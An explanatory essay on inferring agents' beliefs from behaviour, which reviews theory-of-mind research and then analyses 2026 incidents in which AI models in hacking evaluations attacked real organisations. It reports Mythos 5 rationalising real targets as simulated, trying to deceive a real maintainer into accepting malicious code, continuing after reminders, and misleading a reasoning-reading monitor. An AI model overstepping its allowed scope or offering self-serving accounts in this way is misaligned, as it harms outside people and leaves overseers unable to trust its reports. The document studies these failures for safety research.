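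These experiments also test how people infer goals, not beliefs. In both models, the agent knows where the doors and keys are. Without that assumption, the agent that wasted its key might have planned well but wrongly believed there was another key round the corner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a program to infer what simulated agents believe as well as what they want, and can check the program's answers because the simulation contains the true ones. But it assumes that the agents take something close to the shortest path to their goals, and acknowledges that strongly irrational behaviour would break the connection between their intentions and actions.

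### What people think others can bring themselves to believe

Before seeing what someone does, an observer has expectations about what that person could believe. Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) studied these expectations in six experiments in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*. The results suggest that people think of reasoning as a process that we can start but cannot overrule. On this view, someone who thinks a question through ends up with whatever belief is rational given the reasons he has in mind, whether he likes it or not.

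Participants in the first experiment thought that people could easily adopt a belief when they had good evidence for it. They thought people could not reason their way to a belief that went against their evidence unless they could change how the evidence looked to them, for instance by forgetting or suppressing some of it. The second experiment found the same pattern for desires. Participants thought that people could not come to want something they knew would be bad for them unless they could change how good or bad it seemed. The third and fourth experiments compared people who did and did not examine irrational attitudes they already had. The results suggest that people expect rationality to constrain someone only when he is reasoning. The last two experiments extended this to intentions and choices, including choices made under threat.

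Cusimano and colleagues' theory also explains an odd finding from earlier research. People say that a ship's captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm could not have done otherwise, but that he could have if he throws a passenger overboard instead. On this account, the judgments differ because the captain in the first case has only one option that makes sense, and thinking about it will not give him another.

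Someone who shares this view of reasoning will doubt that the drunk man simply decided drunk driving was safe, and will find it easier to believe that he avoided thinking about how much he had drunk. In terms of the cupboard calculation, she gives the strange belief a low starting probability and the muddle a higher one. These starting probabilities seem sensible, but the experiments show only what people think others can believe, not whether those people are right. An observer who uses them may be too slow to accept that someone has an irrational belief.

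### Someone who gets everything backwards

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how often people make mistakes, and of what kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she cannot learn this just by watching them, even if she knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

They call a complete description of what a person would do a policy, and they explain it with a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases, confusions and mistakes. An explanation fits the person's behaviour if *p*(R) is their actual policy, π.

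Every reward function R fits the policy π, because we can pair R with a planner *p* that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(R) = π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any account of what she wants.

Such a planner looks like a cheat, and we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. The main result of the paper is that this does not work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They consider three explanations that fit any policy:

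- She wants nothing at all, and just behaves in this way.
- What she wants, in every situation, is to do exactly what she does, and she always does what she wants.
- What she wants, in every situation, is *not* to do what she does, and she always does what she least wants.

Each of these takes only a little more space to write down than π itself. Any other explanation that fits must also contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much simpler than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming to prove it, that a realistic explanation is probably more complicated because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

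They also have a result that does not depend on it. If we reverse both parts of the realistic explanation, the person wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted, and plans as if she wanted the opposite of what she actually wants. Her behaviour is the same, and the explanation is hardly any longer.

The theorem is about wants, but the same argument applies to beliefs. A woman who believes the cup is on the left and acts against her belief 2% of the time will open the left cupboard 98% of the time, and so will a woman who believes it is on the right and acts against her belief 98% of the time. We can't tell these two women apart by watching which cupboards they open, however many times we watch.

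Asking her would not settle the question, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and a woman who does the opposite of what her beliefs recommend might also say the opposite of what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the realistic explanation would have the shortest description. But they think such a language would be unreasonable, because someone would have had to build the answer into it.

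"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that observers also need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper points out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational, and often agree in these judgments. If the paper's theorem is right, people can do this only because they share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour.

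Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the explanation on which the woman gets everything backwards. But assuming that people are rational is not enough, because the second explanation in the list makes everybody perfectly rational. On that explanation, the drunk man wanted to get into his car at exactly that moment and to fumble with his keys for exactly that long, so he made no mistake. To exclude this explanation, we also have to assume that people want ordinary things, such as safety and sleep, and keep wanting them from day to day.

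These assumptions do not have to be very strong. We might assume only that a sober person who wants a cup, and has just seen where it is, will nearly always open the right cupboard. We can then give the same person several drinks, show her where the cup is, and count how often she opens the wrong cupboard. This resembles Stout's proposal to begin with situations in which the facts are obvious. The assumptions are harder to justify when the agent is unlike us. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of AI systems, so their behaviour fits a great many interpretations.

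### A doctor who makes no mistakes

Even if an agent never makes a mistake and we know exactly what it wants, its behaviour in one setting may not show what it believes about another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients, some with blood pressure at level 0 and others at level 1. Then another drug comes into use, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The AI's earlier choices may not show which treatment it will now think is better.

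Patients come in five equally common kinds, which the AI cannot tell apart. The first three columns of results below show what happens without the second drug. The other columns show what would happen with it, according to two models of the world that the AI might have.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Model A: 0 / 1 | Model B: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | fails | works | fails / works | fails / works |
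| 2 | level 0 | fails | works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | level 0 | works | fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | level 1 | works | works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | level 0 | fails | fails | fails / works | works / fails |

Without the second drug, treatment 0 works in 40% of patients and treatment 1 in 60%, so the AI will choose treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the drug, under model A, treatment 0 works in 20% and treatment 1 in 80%, so the AI would still choose treatment 1. But under model B, treatment 0 works in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%, so the AI would switch to treatment 0. We can't infer which model the AI has from what it has done so far.

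The AI's past behaviour rules out some possibilities. The drug makes no difference to patients of kinds 1 and 4, who already have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works in both kinds and treatment 0 only in kind 4. We know nothing about how the other three kinds would respond. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails in all three and treatment 0 works in them. Treatment 1 then has a success rate of 0.4 and treatment 0 a rate of 0.8, so treatment 1's advantage is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate is 0.2 and treatment 1's is 1, so treatment 0's advantage is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. We could rule out the belief that one treatment is better only if the other's lower bound were above 0. Neither bound is, so the AI might believe that either treatment is better.

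The problem is mainly that too few patients had blood pressure at level 1 to begin with. Suppose a share *q* of patients had it and, as in the example, treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 worked half the time. The lower bound for treatment 1 would be *q* − (*q*/2 + 1 − *q*), or 1.5*q* − 1. In the example *q* is 0.4, which gives −0.4. If *q* were above two thirds, the bound would be positive and we could predict that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

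Bellot and colleagues also allow the agent to be imperfect, which makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the two bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If it is pursuing something that only resembles the patients' health, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82 on one assumption about how close the resemblance is. If we know that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, we can infer nothing from its past behaviour about which treatment it will prefer.

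*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related result about why an agent does worse than it could have. The agent may have a mistaken picture of the world, or it may plan badly even with an accurate one. In some cases, an observer cannot tell how much of the loss is due to each, however many times she watches the agent act. This is true even if she knows the agent's picture of the world and how it plans, because the answer may depend on what would have happened if the agent had done something it never tried.

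### Letting the observer set the goals

An observer can learn more if she can choose the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. Their method resembles Ramsey's, except that the observer sets goals instead of offering bets.

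Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens seven times out of ten when pushed. We tell the robot that it will push the door ten times, but must first press one of two buttons. If it presses the red button, the door must open at most *k* times for it to succeed, and if it presses the blue button, the door must open more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, a competent robot presses blue, because the chance of more than six openings is about 0.65. When *k* is 7, it presses red, because the chance of at most seven openings is about 0.62. We can tell from where it switches that the door opens about 70% of the time, without pushing it ourselves.

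The robot does not have to be perfect. Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in our estimate is then at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, our estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. If *n* is 1,001, it is within about 0.03 even if δ is 0.5. The method also worked in a small simulated world with agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. But we can't use it to learn anything about an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent can act perfectly without any view about how likely its actions are to succeed.

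Several papers from 2026 extend or qualify this result. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that it holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world, if δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires the agent to be competent only on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), however, proves that when an agent is not competent, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. This is a mathematical version of the difficulty with the drunk man. What he does would be sensible in a world where alcohol did not affect driving, but it does not follow that he believes he lives in that world.

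The method recovers how the world actually works, not what the agent believes about it. The two agree because a competent agent has to get these things right. Richens and colleagues say that we can recover something like the agent's own model if we assume instead that it acts nearly as well as possible *according to that model*. This assumption is weaker than that of older theorems, which require complete and consistent preferences. But it still requires that the agent mostly acts on its beliefs, so it helps with occasional lapses but not with someone whose actions no longer follow from his beliefs. They also warn that a good fit doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, since we may be able to find beliefs and preferences that fit even an agent that chooses completely at random.

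### Evidence from outside the choice

Choices alone leave so much open that it makes sense to compare them with other evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test of whether a language model could be acting on the credences it states. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 60% chance of having an infection. If that is all it believes about whether they are infected, it should be no more likely to prescribe antibiotics to those who have an infection than to those who don't. If it is more likely to, its choices depend on information that its stated credence leaves out. An observer can apply this test without knowing the model's preferences. The test also allows for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that happen to be more common when the patient is well.

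When the agent is a computer program, researchers can also examine its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, with a language model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They trained simple classifiers to read from the model's internal activity where it was and whether it had the key, and they inferred what it valued from its moves. They then calculated how far the value of each move fell short of the best available move, given the model's apparent beliefs. Over 3,194 moves, this gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. But the classifiers located the model less accurately after the reasoning than before. The reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's moves fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs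 more precise.

These figures need some caution because the estimate of what the model valued came from the same kind of moves it was supposed to explain. The estimate correctly predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% before, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's preferences rather than from a failure to act on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues accept that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

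They also describe three moves in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it about the same situation, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The model resembles the drunk man who agrees that driving is dangerous and then starts the engine, and an observer faces the same difficulty as the man's friend. Because the researchers asked the question in a separate run, the answer shows that the model could work out where the wall was, but not that it used this information when it moved.

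## What AI agents believed when they broke into real systems during tests

In 2026 the same difficulty arose with real companies instead of a small grid. Anthropic was testing its Claude language models with hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a made-up company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises, they did have access, and some of them broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explained that Claude had believed these systems were part of the exercise. It therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their makers intend.

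In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim about what the models believed. It had made the claim because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, the text a language model produces for itself before it acts. Anthropic now thought this reasoning was biased and that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

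Nobody disputes that the models were trying to find the flag. As with the woman running for her train, we can infer from their aim and their actions that they believed entering these systems would, or might, help. But they could have believed this whether or not they thought the systems were real. A model that thought it had reached a real company, and did not mind, might have looked for the flag there too. An observer who concludes that the models believed the systems were simulated must also assume that they were unwilling to break into real ones. That assumption is charitable, and Anthropic's later experiments gave some reason to doubt it.

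### What Mythos 5 wrote to itself

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. The researchers first read its written reasoning. Early in the run, Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that, if so, its plan would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported two of its reasons in July. Mythos 5 did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the computers' date, which was correctly set to 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

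After that, Mythos 5 hardly ever treated what it saw as real. In September Anthropic found only three cases, about 1% of the model's actions, in which Mythos 5 clearly described new evidence in its reasoning as a sign of the real internet. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%. In five places Mythos 5 responded to signs that it was on the real internet by saying that its next step would work either way. It was not considering a harmful action in any of the five, but the remarks suggest that it did not much care whether the internet was real.

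This method is weak because models do not write down everything that influences them, and what they write may not be honest. Their reasoning can also mislead a reader who takes it at face value. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the record of Mythos 5's actions, and it flagged about 1% of them when it could read the reasoning but about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. The monitor had treated the environment as simulated because Mythos 5 wrote that it was, much as Anthropic had in July.

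### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. The researchers showed each result from the run to a separate copy of the model that had seen nothing else. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly recognised 1% during the run.

This comparison overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 could ignore it. The copies also had not seen the prompt, which said that there was no internet access. A model that has good reason to trust its instructions should discount some evidence against them. Suppose the prompt made Mythos 5 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one result, it should still have been 98% sure. After ten independent results,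 the odds would be 1,024 to 99 in favour of a real system, so it should have been about 91% sure that the system was real. The results were not independent, since anyone who faked one part of the internet convincingly would probably have faked the rest too, so ten might not be enough. But Mythos 5 saw hundreds, and if anything it became more confident that they were simulated.

The result shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but not that it secretly did so during the run. The copies were separate runs, and the original had no access to their conclusions. Similarly, if a doctor reads an X-ray while tired and sees a fracture in it when she looks again on a better day, we know that she had the skill to see it, but she may still have missed it the first time.

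### Questions in the middle of the run

The researchers could question Mythos 5 at any point in the run by cutting off the record there, adding a question, and letting the model answer. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model carried out the most harmful step. The figure jumped to about 40% late in the run, after the software replaced the long record with a summary for the second time. Perhaps Mythos 5 had more doubts when it could see less of its earlier reasoning, although the first summary had no such effect.

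Mythos 5's answers also depended on things that were not evidence. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic describes both effects as small.

Sometimes Mythos 5 gave a figure, such as a 10% chance of harm, and the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the figure and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less, although it had learned nothing in between except that it had to justify itself. The first answer was compatible with believing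 in a simulation, but a 5% chance is a large risk to take when strangers could be harmed.

Asking an AI agent what it believes may change what it believes. The wording of the question also matters. Mythos 5 often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When two of its answers contradict each other, at least one is not an honest report of a settled belief, but we can't tell which.

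### Changing what it saw

In the remaining behavioural method, the researchers went back to a point in the run, edited the evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. This method does not rely on the model to describe itself. If Mythos 5 was willing to act only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it hold back.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that its target was real did not make it less likely to go ahead. It said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns with the original evidence and about 88% with the stronger signs, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns in both cases. The rate was also about 45% when the researchers added signs that the internet was fake. In one rerun, it noted that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation, and went ahead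 anyway.

This is the best evidence against what Anthropic said in July, but it does not show that Mythos 5 didn't care whether its target was real. If it hadn't cared, it would have carried on when the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet. Instead, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 would apparently stop if it was certain that the target was real, whereas a careful agent would have stopped if there was even a small chance of that. If so, its going ahead shows only that it was not certain, and an observer who assumed it was careful would wrongly conclude that it was almost sure the target was simulated.

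The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it was allowed to interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one further turn, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Three turns probably didn't change what it believed about the rules. The decline looks more like a failure of control, in which the model becomes less likely to follow an instruction as it returns to what it was doing.

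Reruns also have weaknesses. The edits may look artificial, and the earlier part of the record stays in place, so a model may continue harmful behaviour partly because it is already under way.

### Looking inside

Anthropic could examine Mythos 5's internal activity for evidence of whether it was sincere, which people usually can't do with a human speaker's brain. One of Anthropic's tools turns this activity into a paragraph of ordinary English. Another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

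The first tool described the environment as real at 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called it simulated, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The second tool found activity associated with uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar text. When the researchers applied the first tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, the tool described the model as rationalising in 103 (4%).

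Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only a score for one word at a time. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text, since Mythos 5 was writing out a case for continuing. Even if the tools worked perfectly, finding the idea of reality in a model's activity would not show that it believed its target was real, just as a person has to think of a snake in order to deny that there is one on the next stool.

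Davidson's account of wishful thinking describes Mythos 5 better than simple ignorance or lying does. Pursuing the flag seems to have led it to conclude that the internet was simulated, much as the young man's wish for a well-turned calf led him to think he had one. Anthropic did not find evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. This favours the third of our four views, that one mind can hold states that do not fit together, because Mythos 5 knew enough to read the evidence correctly but did not use that knowledge where it mattered. The reminders' failure suggests that the fourth view is also partly right.

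### A research model that stopped

The second model was an unreleased model that Anthropic was using for research. When its target stopped working, it got onto the internet and tested at length whether the internet was real. It decided it was in a replica of the entire internet, and then attacked outside systems. Near the end, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken some encouragement from this.

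The researchers also reran the model from the point where it had stopped, letting it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But the chances may not be independent, and Anthropic does not know whether a model that had carried on once would have carried on indefinitely.

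The model's behaviour did depend on what it concluded. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. It never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, or when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. So in most reruns the model probably failed to conclude that the company was real, rather than concluding this and attacking anyway. However, a sentence placed in a model's reasoning may work partly as an instruction.

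This model was also biased. When copies of it saw the evidence from its period of testing one piece at a time, they judged 66% of it to be signs of a real system, but in its reasoning during the run, the model described only 31% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the bias when the researchers raised it. It conceded at least part of the charge in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and said the environment was real. But when they asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases it then continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

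It also seems not to have wanted to attack anyone outside the exercise. When the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone. When it didn't have this option and had unmistakable evidence that the systems it had found were real, it left them alone but looked for others that might be simulated.

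An interpreter in Davidson's or Dennett's style can make good sense of most of this. The model intended to attack only systems that were part of the exercise, thought these were, and stopped when it thought otherwise. But it had arrived at that belief irrationally. In this case, Anthropic's July statement about what the model believed may have been largely right, even though Anthropic had too little evidence to support it.

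### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It did not think the company was simulated. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real, and when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. But it also said in 75% of answers that it had permission. When the researchers asked it to divide its confidence among the possibilities, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had agreed to take part, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

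The reruns support what Opus 4.7 said. With the original record, it used the company's systems in about 69% of cases. Adding further proof that the company was real, a document showing it had existed for years, left the rate almost unchanged at about 67%. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note in the user's instructions reduced it to zero. What Opus 4.7 believed about permission therefore affected whether it used the systems.

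The first view fits this case well. Opus 4.7 was trying to find the flag and thought that the company's systems might contain it and that it was allowed to search them. Its goal and beliefs were consistent with each other, though one of the beliefs was false and it had not tried to check it. It questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns. A one in four chance of attacking an unrelated company should have stopped it, and a one in twenty chance should have stopped Mythos 5.

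Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission was also easily shaken. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's working systems, it conceded every time that it had none. The question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with people might concede the point whatever it had believed before. But we would also expect Opus 4.7 to concede if it had never considered the matter. On Stout's account, something that would have to think before it could act on a claim does not yet believe it, so we need not say that Opus 4.7 knew all along that it was trespassing.

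Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The model never called its environment a simulation either, but it nearly always treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the test prevented it, so it would have been wrong to infer from its persistence that it was determined to succeed.

### Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real

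The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in its own tests in July, although it had left internet access on deliberately. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, was more cautious than Anthropic had been about what the model believed. It said that the evidence was mixed and that AISI could not be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

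Mythos 5 could believe that some things were real and others were not. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real". Mythos 5 still seems to have concluded that the developers on the site were part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested what the model would do with better information. When it was about to attack, Mythos 5 was relying on a summary of its work so far. They removed wording from this summary that wrongly described people as simulated, and added up to sixteen clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would have consequences for real people. A program without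 internet access simulated the results of whatever the model did next.

After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all sixteen in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, even though the facts they gave should have been enough to stop it. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

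This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement made Mythos 5 abandon its route. The situations differed in many ways, but timing may explain part of the conflict. Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model had read, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary at the start of up to 50 turns. As we have seen, a reminder quickly lost its effect on Mythos 5.

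Järviniemi and colleagues asked their questions in runs separate from the attacks, so the answers do not show what Mythos 5 was thinking as it attacked. The results also depend on which question was asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

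Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the scenario from the same starting point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

### Bad reasons that all point the same way

The reasons Mythos 5 gave are the clearest sign of bias in AISI's study. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 83% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged character, although many human programmers use such tools. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. This argument is circular because it assumes that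 attacking the maintainer was the solution.

The researchers found no plainly invalid arguments that the maintainer *was* real, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence would make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also produced more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 wrote increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. A language model reviewed the 25 runs and rated the new evidence as favouring a real maintainer in 18 of them and a simulated one in only one.

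If this is right, it reverses the explanation that Anthropic gave in July. Anthropic supposed that Mythos 5 attacked its targets because it believed they were simulated, but Mythos 5 may have said they were simulated because it was already attacking them. In 150 simulated hacking exercises that Anthropic ran later, Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful in 82%, and never while stating that both the systems and the people were real. Both explanations predict this pattern. Only the reruns with edited evidence distinguish them, because editing the evidence changes what the model says about reality but leaves its actions mostly unchanged.

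Another drawback of the simulated exercises is that a model that says it is in a simulation is correct, and may have inferred this soundly from a clumsy test. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In their wider set of 100 scenarios, it said in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

Nobody knows exactly where the bias comes from. AISI's researchers suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its training records and found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. These did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against AISI's explanation. Anthropic also points out that many training tasks really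 are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

The evidence about what reduces the bias is better. Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 extra training, which included impossible tasks where the model earned a reward only for accepting that the task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, its median score fell from 6 to 2. The version Anthropic released, which had not had this training, scored 4.

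### Whether there was a belief to find

All of this assumes that language models have beliefs. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold one, and the theories of belief considered here differ on whether models can. If believing something is being disposed to feel convinced of it, as Smithies, Lennon and Samuels think, we would have to know whether Mythos 5 feels anything, and we can't learn that from any of the five methods. Stout denied that the computers he considered had purposes, and therefore that they had beliefs. But he was writing in 1991, and Mythos 5 behaves much more like the purposive systems he describes, because it found another way to reach its goal when one failed.

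For Dennett, a model has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour, so the right way to look for them is to change the evidence and see how the model responds. By this standard, the research model believed for most of its run that it was in a replica of the internet, and Opus 4.7 believed that the company was real. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It said that its target was simulated, and it interpreted new evidence accordingly, but its actions hardly changed when it began to say that the target might be real. Schwitzgebel would probably describe it as in between believing and not believing that the target was simulated.

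A more practical objection is that even if models have beliefs, we lack a reliable science for identifying them. To check a method of detecting beliefs, we would need models whose beliefs we already know, just as we check a thermometer against a known temperature. The five methods are also not fully independent, because two rely on the model's own words and language models did much of the grading in the others. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For this dispute, though, the reruns seem more informative, because they do not require Mythos 5 to be honest or understand itself.

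We can also test whether a model acts on its stated beliefs, as in the antibiotics test, without first settling what it really believes. Mythos 5 fails a rough version of that test, because its statements about reality changed a great deal but its choices did not. Written reasoning seemed to help the model on the grid act on its beliefs, but in its reasoning Mythos 5 may instead have adjusted its stated beliefs to fit its actions.

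METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff. In the meantime, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that people who test models treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model states in its reasoning that nothing is real. They note that OpenAI found its models describing their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real.
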